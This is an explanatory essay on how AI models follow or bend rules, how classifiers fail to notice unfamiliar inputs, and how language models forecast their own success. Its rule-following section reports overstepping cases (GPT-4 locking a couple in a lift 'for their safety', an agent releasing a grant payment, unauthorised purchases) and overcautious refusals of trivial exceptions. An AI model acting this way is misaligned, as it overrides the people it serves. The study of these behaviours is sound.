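Both research groups tested GPT-4o, which considered a rule's purpose when judging violations but refused nearly all exceptions. These results are compatible because judging a violation means deciding what a rule covers. Granting an exception means deciding what to do about a case the rule does cover, and whether one has the authority to do it. For example, someone can agree that paying $10.01 breaks the friend's limit and still buy the flour.

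The contrast could also arise because Nunes and colleagues stated the purpose of each rule, while the friend in the flour scenario never explains the $10 limit. Perhaps models use a rule's purpose when they are given it but are reluctant to guess it. Researchers could test this directly by asking the same model both questions about the same cases, with and without the purpose.

### Newer models in law and shopping

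The models in the exceptions experiment date from 2025 or earlier, but researchers have since tested newer ones on related tasks. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman has been badly injured in a car accident, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs her compensation. The court has valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive the full amount, but Kansas law, as the case materials describe it, would cap it at $250,000.

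Some judges had to apply a firm rule that selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply a looser standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. For the experiment, this was defined as the state where both people lived. By that definition, the human judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%.

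Posner and Saran suspect that many of the judges were trying to be fair. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. They avoided it more under the loose standard than under the firm rule. The standard arguably allows some of these decisions, so they may not be errors. Posner and Saran leave open whether the newer models' strictness makes them better or worse judges than humans.

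A model can also depart from a rule without exercising good judgement. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, which was always right under the standard and always wrong under the rule. It therefore followed the law only half the time, which made it look about as flexible as the human judges.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o was also stricter than human judges, but only as "a matter of degree", and it agreed with them most of the time. The newer result is more extreme, but it comes from a single dispute, and the models were asked which law applied and were not invited to set it aside.

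A shopping experiment comes closer to the flour case. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents that could buy clothes for a user with a stated price limit. When a suitable item cost 20% more than the limit, the models went ahead with the purchase only 0.4% of the time. Refusing to overspend by 20% is much easier to defend than refusing over a cent, and the study did not ask people about this case. Still, the result suggests that recent models treat an explicit limit as firm.

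### One rule alone and one rule among many

Models are less rigid when they have to interpret a long list of general principles. AI companies write such lists to describe how their models should behave, and developers can use a second model, called a judge model, to check whether an answer complies. If judge models interpret a principle differently, training with them will produce different behaviour from the same text.

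*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement among five open models on 56 principles adapted from those Anthropic had published for Claude. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the test conversations. For the principle that an answer should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%. The models came out before 2026, and a single dissenting model was enough to count as disagreement. The principles are also vague enough that careful people might disagree about them.

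Where a narrow reading and a broad, purpose-based reading gave opposite answers, all five models tended towards the broad one. This doesn't necessarily make them lenient, because a broad reading can extend a rule as well as relax it. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 controls a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. A passenger tells it that there is a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seem unaware of this ask for the lobby, GPT-4 reads the law according to its purpose and takes the alarming step of locking them in for their own safety.

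Telling the judge models which method of interpretation to use generally reduced their disagreement, though the best method depended on the principle. Agreement helps developers who want predictable training, but five models can agree on a bad interpretation.

The same model may apply a rule differently when other rules accompany it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 500 conversations using 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's published specification. The models judged the conversations against each rule alone and then as part of the full set. Depending on the model, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full set, and the models were almost always more lenient when the rate changed.

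In one conversation, a user asks whether a ten-year-old can safely take melatonin to sleep, and the AI recommends trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but flagged no violations when given all 57 rules. In effect, the longer list created an unwritten exception. The affected rules included those on respecting the letter and spirit of instructions and staying within an agreed scope of autonomy.

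The percentages describe how many rules shifted, not how many individual judgements changed. The stricter reading is not always correct, since lawyers also interpret a provision in the light of those around it. But a legal system usually states which provision takes priority, whereas the judge model gives one priority without stating which.

Liao and colleagues also compared a model's verdict on the whole set of rules with the verdict implied by its separate judgements, counting any single violation as a violation of the set. The two verdicts conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations when there were two rules and 40–80% when there were 57. Some of this increase could come from false alarms adding up. If a model wrongly flagged each rule 2% of the time, independently, it would flag at least one of 57 rules in 68% of conversations. False alarms would not explain why models judge the same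 rule more leniently when it is part of the set.

Making the models go through every rule in turn reduced conflicts for three models but increased them for two. Training one model to match its separate judgements worked better, cutting its conflict rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exemptions also helped.

DiSorbo and colleagues gave their models one short policy at a time, so their results may overstate how rigidly an agent would follow a long manual. In an example from *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a small model followed a rule when the user stated it directly, but when the same rule was in an internal document, the model applied a written exception too broadly and released a grant payment.

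### Should the shopper spend the extra cent?

The case for buying the flour is that the friend wants a cake and probably chose $10 as the limit because it is a round number. An extra cent does no noticeable harm, while going home without flour may ruin the birthday. A person who refused to buy it would seem obtuse or spiteful, and a shopping agent that behaved this way would soon lose its users.

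But the limit is the friend's to set, and they may have reasons for it that the shopper doesn't know about, such as having exactly $10 left in an account or having already added a margin to what they wanted to pay. If one cent over is acceptable, it is hard to see why two cents would not be, so the shopper ends up choosing a new limit for someone else's money. If an agent shops for many people, sellers could also learn how far over the limit it will go and set their prices to match.

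People can usually make small exceptions to a rule without going on to make large ones. To do the same, a model has to distinguish a trivial violation from a serious one, guess what the rule is for and recognise whose decision it is. This is a distinct competence, and Schauer's case for rigid rules applies to a model that lacks it. The fine-tuned models became lenient mainly where people were lenient, so they had learned some of this competence.

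The models learned to match members of the public, who may not be the right standard. In the flour case, the decision should depend on what this particular friend would want, which a survey of strangers can only help to guess. In the food stamps case, 79.1% of respondents would help the family that was a dollar over the limit, but their approval does not give a welfare officer the power to do so. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policy more closely than the public does, and that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences.

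Much of the disagreement over the flour disappears if the shopper can call the friend. The experiment did not offer this option, although GPT-4o suggested something close to it in one refusal, when it recommended leaving the flour and telling the friend about the price. The experiment counted this as a "no", the same as going home without telling the friend. Some of the rigidity in the results may therefore come from forcing a choice between obeying and overriding, when a sensible assistant would ask the friend. Asking would not help in the red-light case, because the person on the pavement needs attention at once.

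Shimizu and colleagues did include the option to ask, but their models used it in only 4% of cases. Fifteen people imagined themselves as the shopper and chose how far the agent should go. They wanted it to check with them first in 50% of cases. Even when the item suited the user, was returnable and cost less than the limit, they allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 judgements. The models that stopped at the limit therefore bought too freely below it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the prompt told the models that the user didn't want to hear from them unless it was truly necessary.

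When the researchers gave each model a short description of one person's preferences, the models asked in 32% of cases on average and made fewer purchases that the person had not authorised. They also held back from 36% of the purchases the person would have allowed, up from 15%.

How well asking works also depends on whether the person pays attention to the question. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote standing rules for an agent mostly told it to ask them. When it did, they approved many actions that went beyond their original request.

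## Why learned systems fail to notice unfamiliar inputs

An assistant can ask about a problem only if it detects the problem. This is easy in the flour case because the price and the limit are both in the conversation. It is much harder when an input resembles nothing in the training data, because a learned system normally still returns an answer, often with high confidence.

### From scores to probabilities

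An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class in its training data, such as "cat" and "dog". A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the probability of class *k* is

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …)

where exp(*s*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *s*. The exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

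A classifier that must divide all of its probability among the classes it already has cannot express that an input fits none of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of showing an airplane to a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs. If the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs in the training photographs, one of the two classes may get nearly all the probability.

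Softmax also discards any sign of a poor fit that the scores might have carried, because its output depends only on the differences between them. Scores of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of −50 and −52. A probability of 88% for "cat" means that "cat" fits much better than "dog". This hardly matters for photographs from the training source, since each one shows a cat or a dog, and good calibration can make the 88% accurate. For a photograph of an airplane, the 88% does not measure how likely the image is to show a cat.

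Reading the raw scores doesn't reliably solve this, because the usual training objective also depends only on the differences between them. Training also doesn't reward a network for learning what distinguishes its classes from everything else. Li and colleagues point out that a network can separate cars from trucks perfectly without any feature that separates both from dogs.

### Confidence far from the data

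Many image classifiers are ReLU networks. They alternate weighted sums with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a network assigns some class a confidence close to 100% when an input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

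Each ReLU either passes its number on or returns zero. As long as no ReLU switches between the two, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, so the scores are linear functions of the input. The switching points divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.

Now take an input and multiply it by a growing number *a*, which moves it outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it, so the ray can't leave a region and come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the score of class *k* is

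*s*ₖ = *m*ₖ*a* + *c*ₖ

where the slope *m*ₖ and the constant *c*ₖ stay fixed. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of every other class, and its lead over each of them grows in proportion to *a*. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the leading class's exponential gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes)

As the leads grow without limit, the exponentials shrink towards zero and *p* tends to 1.

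Suppose two classes have scores of 2*a* and *a*. The first class leads by *a*, so its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*)), which is 0.73 at *a* = 1, 0.993 at *a* = 5 and 0.99995 at *a* = 10. As *a* grows, the input moves further from anything in the training data without looking any more like the first class.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in a region; identical slopes would be unlikely in a trained network. It applies to the usual convolutional image networks, but not to the attention layers of language models, because those layers are not piecewise linear.

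Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides every score by a constant. In the example, dividing by 2 lowers the probability at *a* = 10 to 0.993, but at *a* = 20 it is back to 0.99995. Setting a cut-off with held-out familiar examples, as in conformal prediction, also offers no guarantee about unfamiliar inputs.

Some other classifiers do give low-confidence predictions far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each training example's influence on the scores fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, and each of *K* classes gets a probability of about 1/*K*. The researchers called finding ordinary neural networks with the same guarantee an important open problem.

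The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, which can't move infinitely far away because pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied their pixel values until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was only 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. Across four classifiers, between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images still received over 95% confidence.

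They also tried training networks to give noise equal probabilities for every class, even after a search for small changes to the noise that would raise confidence. The results for the CIFAR-10 classifier show where this helped:

| Average confidence on | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Its own kind of photograph | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
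| Photographs of other things (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The noise training worked best on the images least like photographs and hardly worked on unfamiliar photographs, which a classifier is much more likely to encounter in use. The networks were small, but later work on larger ones has found the same difficulty with unfamiliar images that look much like familiar ones.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

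A model might give a patient a 50% chance of having a disease because its training data included thousands of similar patients, half of whom had the disease. But its formula could also return 50% if the training data included nobody like this patient.

In the first case the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness or overlap in the cases themselves, and it would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities. In the second case it is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge, and more training data should reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of measurements. More records with the same measurements would not help with the first patient, but a further blood test might.

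In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) connect this distinction to two reasons for abstaining. A system can reject ambiguous cases, which lie close to the boundary between two classes, or novel cases, which lie far from the training data. One medical system they cite withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. A single softmax probability can't support both policies, because either kind of uncertainty can produce the same 50%.

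### Ensembles and shared blind spots

Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by considering many possible versions of a network, each with different parameter values. They start with a probability distribution over these values and give more weight to those that fit the training data well. If the plausible versions give different answers for an input, the training data was not enough to determine the answer. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so researchers approximate it.

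A deep ensemble is a popular and simpler method. Developers train the same network several times, changing only random elements such as its starting values, and compare the results. They can then split the uncertainty using entropy, a measure that is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The average entropy serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Here is how it works for the probability of "cat":

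| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 99%, half 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The method distinguishes the first two rows, which a single averaged probability of 50% would not. The last row is still a problem, because members that are all wrong about an airplane produce exactly the same numbers as members that are all right about a cat.

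Ensemble members are likely to make the same mistakes because they have the same design and training data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that ensembles capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, and that this appears to be larger than the uncertainty due to which examples happened to be in the data. But both kinds of uncertainty concern how much trained networks vary. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that the estimates also need to include bias, the error that remains after averaging over that variation, and that existing methods leave it out.

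An ensemble can misreport epistemic uncertainty as noise when its members make similar errors. In one demonstration, an ensemble had to fit a curve to scattered points. On the left, the true curve bends sharply and the points have almost no noise. On the right, the curve is simple but the points are noisy. A good method would report high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right. Instead, the members all missed the bends on the left in much the same way, partly because training penalised complicated curves. Because they agreed, the epistemic estimate stayed low, and the ensemble treated the gap between its curve and the points as noise. A user would have wrongly concluded that further learning could not help on the left, where it was most needed.

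Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divided a language model's avoidable prediction error into a visible part, which combining the predictions of an ensemble's members removes, and an invisible part, which remains because the members share it. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. For the DataDecide family of open models, trained on web text, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%. Ensembles should therefore reveal a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models, although the exact share depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is in itself.

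This result helps to interpret the finding in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) that measured epistemic uncertainty collapses in wider networks. This may happen because a large network behaves like an ensemble internally and averages away its own disagreements. Less disagreement in a larger model can mean that it has less left to learn, but it can also mean that its remaining errors are harder to see. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that ensemble members disagree less when they share more of their training. Fine-tuning several copies of one model takes much less compute than training several models from scratch, but it loses much of the benefit of an ensemble.

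Disagreement does carry some information about unfamiliar material. In the same study, ensembles disagreed more on specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas. Disagreement is less informative for images. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested the intuition that ensemble members disagree once the training data no longer constrains them. The intuition holds in simple demonstrations, but with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, disagreement was a poor detector of all three sets of unfamiliar images.

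Li and colleagues explain why a Bayesian method can fail to notice unfamiliar inputs. Its epistemic uncertainty is about how to separate the known classes, which is different from uncertainty about whether an input belongs to any of them. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, the method would become certain of how to separate the two and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, even though it could still be shown an airplane. In their own test, with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, an approximate Bayesian detector became worse at spotting images of other things as its training data grew.

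### Modelling the inputs themselves

A more direct approach is to train a second model on the inputs without their labels. This model assigns each image a density, which is high where it predicts many images and low where it predicts few. The classifier could then refuse to classify any image with a low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that using low density to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The model assigned the house numbers a far higher density than new CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured density in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so a lower figure means a higher density. The house numbers averaged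 2.389 bits and the new CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464, a difference of about 3,300 bits across the 3,072 colour values in each image.

The same thing happened with two other types of model and with several other pairs of image collections. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, so this was another failure that the models in an ensemble shared. But when a model was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density.

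Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 photographs. The two collections have similar average colour values, but the house numbers vary less around them. To see why this matters, suppose 3,072 independent values each follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every value is 0, but a random draw practically never lands near that point, because the small deviations add up and put it about 55 units away. An input close to the centre would have an extremely high density and still be nothing like a typical draw. Images of a single colour are a real example, and they had the highest density of all.

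Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with high density can contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why a model that assigns high density to images of house numbers never generates any.

Researchers have found partial fixes. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether the density of inputs is typical, which flags densities that are too high as well as too low. This worked in several of the difficult cases. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) shows that simple images get the highest densities and corrects for complexity, with results comparable to the best methods of the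 time. Kamkari and colleagues combine density with an estimate of how many directions an image can vary in, and report results that match or beat the best available.

But even a perfect model of familiar inputs lacks half of the necessary information. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of an input *x* among familiar inputs, *q*(*x*) its density among unfamiliar ones, and π the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *x* is unfamiliar is

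π*q*(*x*) / (π*q*(*x*) + (1 − π)*p*(*x*))

A low *p*(*x*) is therefore suspicious only if *q*(*x*) is at least as high, and the training data contains no information about *q*. Li and colleagues found that improving a model of the familiar images sometimes made detection worse, and that a diffusion transformer, a more modern type of image generator, could also fail.

### What a detector can learn from familiar inputs alone

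The formal version of the problem has two sources of inputs, one familiar and one unfamiliar. During training, the learner receives samples only from the familiar source, and it knows neither the unfamiliar source nor π. It must produce a detector that accepts or flags each new input. The detector's risk is the share of inputs it gets wrong:

risk = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × miss rate

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls detecting unfamiliar inputs learnable if some procedure's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration. In the full version of the problem, the system must also label familiar inputs correctly.

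"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can come from any pair of sources, except in trivial cases where the detector has no choice to make. The difficulty is that the sources can overlap. Suppose that 10% of familiar images belong to an ambiguous group, and that the unfamiliar source produces only images that look the same as these. If π is the fraction of all inputs that are unfamiliar, flagging the group gives a risk of 10% × (1 − π), and accepting it gives a risk of π. When 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the risk is 9.9% for flagging and 1% for accepting. When half are unfamiliar, it is 5% for flagging and 50% for accepting. The training sample contains only familiar images, so it is the same in both situations, and no procedure can choose correctly in both.

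Fang and colleagues prove that the problem can remain even when the sources never overlap, if three conditions hold. First, the available detectors have a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many inputs they can divide up in every possible way. Second, for any input, at least one detector would flag it. Third, there is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept. Because of the first condition, the detectors cannot draw every possible boundary, so for some pairs of sources they again have to trade false alarms against misses, and the right trade again depends on π.

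Measuring success by AUROC removes π from the calculation, but Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for it. The ranking that works best for one unfamiliar source may work badly for another, and the learner has seen no examples from either.

For standard neural networks, when the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is provably learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this offers little practical reassurance because a small colour image can take about 10 to the power 7,398 forms. Detection is also provably learnable, given a suitable set of detectors, when the two sources are always at least a certain distance apart and the inputs occupy a bounded space.

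Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every pair of sources. Non-uniform learnability lets the amount of data depend on the distribution, so a procedure can keep collecting examples for longer when the familiar inputs are more varied. This turns several negative results into positive ones:

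| What the learner can assume | Learnable if the data needed may vary? | Learnable with one sample size for all? |
|---|---|---|
| The sources do not overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum gap separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one source's density changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
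| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

If the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, the learner can draw a ball around each training example, with a radius equal to the gap, and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. No unfamiliar input can be that close to a familiar one, so the detector never misses an unfamiliar input. It raises many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as more examples fill the familiar region. If that region might be enormous, nobody can say in advance how many examples are needed, but the procedure still succeeds eventually.

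Relaxing the definition does not help without a gap or some other structure. Any finite sample leaves spaces between its examples, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of them. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no procedure can guarantee an expected risk below π(1 − π) for every pair of non-overlapping sources, where π is the proportion of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, while a detector that never raises an alarm has a risk of 10%.

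The positive results therefore depend on finding a measure of distance that places unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones. Many practical detectors measure distance between a network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes just before the scores. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested whether such a detector could identify dogs as unfamiliar. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had not needed any feature that separates dogs from cats, so there was hardly any gap between them, and the theorem about gaps, though correct, was of little help.

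### Unfamiliar inputs and likely mistakes

An unfamiliar input is not always one that the system will get wrong, and a familiar one is not always safe. A classifier for cats and dogs could meet all four combinations:

| | Likely to be right | Likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A clear photograph of a cat | A photograph of a cat and a dog, when only one label counts as correct |
| Unfamiliar | A slightly grainy photograph of a cat from a new camera | An airplane |

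Li and colleagues argue that common detectors fail to distinguish these cases because they don't directly test whether an input comes from a different source. Detectors based on confidence measure the classifier's uncertainty between known labels, while those based on features measure how unusual the network's internal values are.

ImageNet contains many photographs that, like the one of the cat and dog, show several objects but have only one official label. Classifiers were unusually uncertain about these photographs, although they came from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues tested whether confidence-based detectors could tell them from unfamiliar photographs, the detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The detectors also often failed to flag unfamiliar images. Across 14 image models, with the cut-off set to flag 5% of familiar images, they missed over 60% of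 unfamiliar ones on average.

How much this failure matters depends on the detector's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent wrong answers, flagging an ambiguous photograph is useful even though it is familiar, and missing an unfamiliar input may be harmless. In one test, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another missed more than 95% of examples from a different collection, but the task was the same, so many of its answers may have been right. If a model has no category for airplanes, confidently labelling one is a failure whether the detector is meant to catch wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs.

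A system might be right about an unfamiliar input, but the unfamiliarity weakens the evidence that the system is competent to handle it. For example, if a new camera produces grainy pictures, someone has to test an image classifier on them before relying on its answers.

Making classifiers more cautious can also cause them to misclassify inputs they would otherwise have got right. Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images improved detection in most of Li and colleagues' tests of new classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the classes the network had been trained on, which it should have recognised.

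Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Larger models trained on more varied data detect unfamiliar images better, because they learn more features that might set an image apart. However, progress on the hard cases was slow. Li and colleagues trained a simple detector on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which would not be possible for a real detector, and even for the largest model they tested, its AUROC was below 95%.

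### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

A detector can look accurate in tests and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

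Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. The detector's error rates are low, but familiar inputs outnumber unfamiliar ones 99 to 1, so false alarms on a small share of familiar inputs make up most of the total. If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, about 68% of alarms would be correct. If only 0.1% were unfamiliar, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct. AUROC does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

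The detector is still informative, because an alarm raises the chance that an input is unfamiliar from 1% to 16%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.05%. But the example assumes a better detector than the image detectors that Li and colleagues tested. If a detector misses 60% of unfamiliar inputs at the same false-alarm rate, only about 7% of its alarms are correct. Even a detector that catches 95% of them would need a false-alarm rate of just under 1%, instead of 5%, for half of its alarms to be correct.

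## How well language models predict their own success

A user can ask a language model how likely it is to succeed at a task, whereas an image classifier needs a separate detector to flag an unfamiliar photograph. The language model generates this estimate like any other text, so it may not match the model's real success rate. Researchers have tested these estimates mostly on programming tasks, because running the code shows whether the model succeeded.

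The best time to ask a model how likely it is to succeed depends on the decision being made. A forecast before an attempt helps decide whether the model should take the task on or leave it to a person or a stronger model. A forecast during the attempt could be used to stop a failing run before it wastes more time or breaks something. An estimate afterwards helps decide whether to accept the result, check it or try again. Estimates often don't improve from one stage to the next, even though the model has more information at each.

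### Forecasts before an attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They warned the models that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately from making the estimates, and all of them had overestimated their success rates. Most models' estimates were still better than chance at separating the tasks they solved from those they failed (AUROC above 0.5).

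The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise have used it to solve the task before predicting whether it would succeed.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found the same overconfidence in newer models on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure systems, repair software or process data. They tested GLM-5.2, a large open model, and two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and a further-trained version of it, Tmax-9B. Each model read the task description and stated its chance of success before starting the task. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points.

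| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: success rate | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| TBLite: average forecast | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| TBLite: overconfidence | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: average forecast | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence | 15 | 24 | 41 |

All three models lowered their forecasts for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder of the two benchmarks, but by less than their success rates fell. Forecasts for individual tasks were sometimes further off than the averages. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

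### Nine contracts for a dollar each

In the second experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the model played a contractor who received nine offers, one at a time, each for a single Python task. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for an incorrect one, and it learned the result of each accepted contract before the next offer.

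The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and used all 512 possible nine-task sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every task would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as one that declined every task. A model that accepted only the solvable tasks would average $4.50 per sequence.

Even at the ninth contract, every model predicted a success rate above 50%, although it could not complete half of the tasks. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve.

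A model can earn more by being more selective, even if it gets no better at telling which tasks it can do. In an invented example, a model is offered ten tasks, of which it could complete five, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It gives 90% confidence to four tasks it can do and two it can't, and 70% to the other four, of which it can do one. If it accepts every task above 50%, it takes all ten and earns nothing. If it accepts only those above 80%, it takes six, succeeds at four and earns $2. Its forecasts are the same in both cases, so its AUROC stays at 0.7.

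Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. For each model, they looked for a threshold, a forecast above which it accepted and below which it declined, and let this vary with the money earned so far. Thresholds accounted for nearly all of the decisions. The researchers then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. If a model with *w* dollars is indifferent at a forecast of *p*, then

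*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

where *u*(*w*) is the value it places on having *w* dollars. The scale is arbitrary, so let *u*(0) be 0 and *u*(1) be 1. If the threshold at zero dollars is 75%, *u*(−1) comes out at −3, which means that losing a dollar matters three times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this way.

This is a modest kind of rationality. Any thresholds between 0 and 100% produce a *u* that rises with wealth, so the equation adds little to the finding that the thresholds exist. The models also gave the forecast and the decision in one line, so it was easy to keep the two consistent. However, other evidence also suggests that models act on their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helped predict when four models would abstain, even after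 accounting for the probabilities they assigned to their answers.

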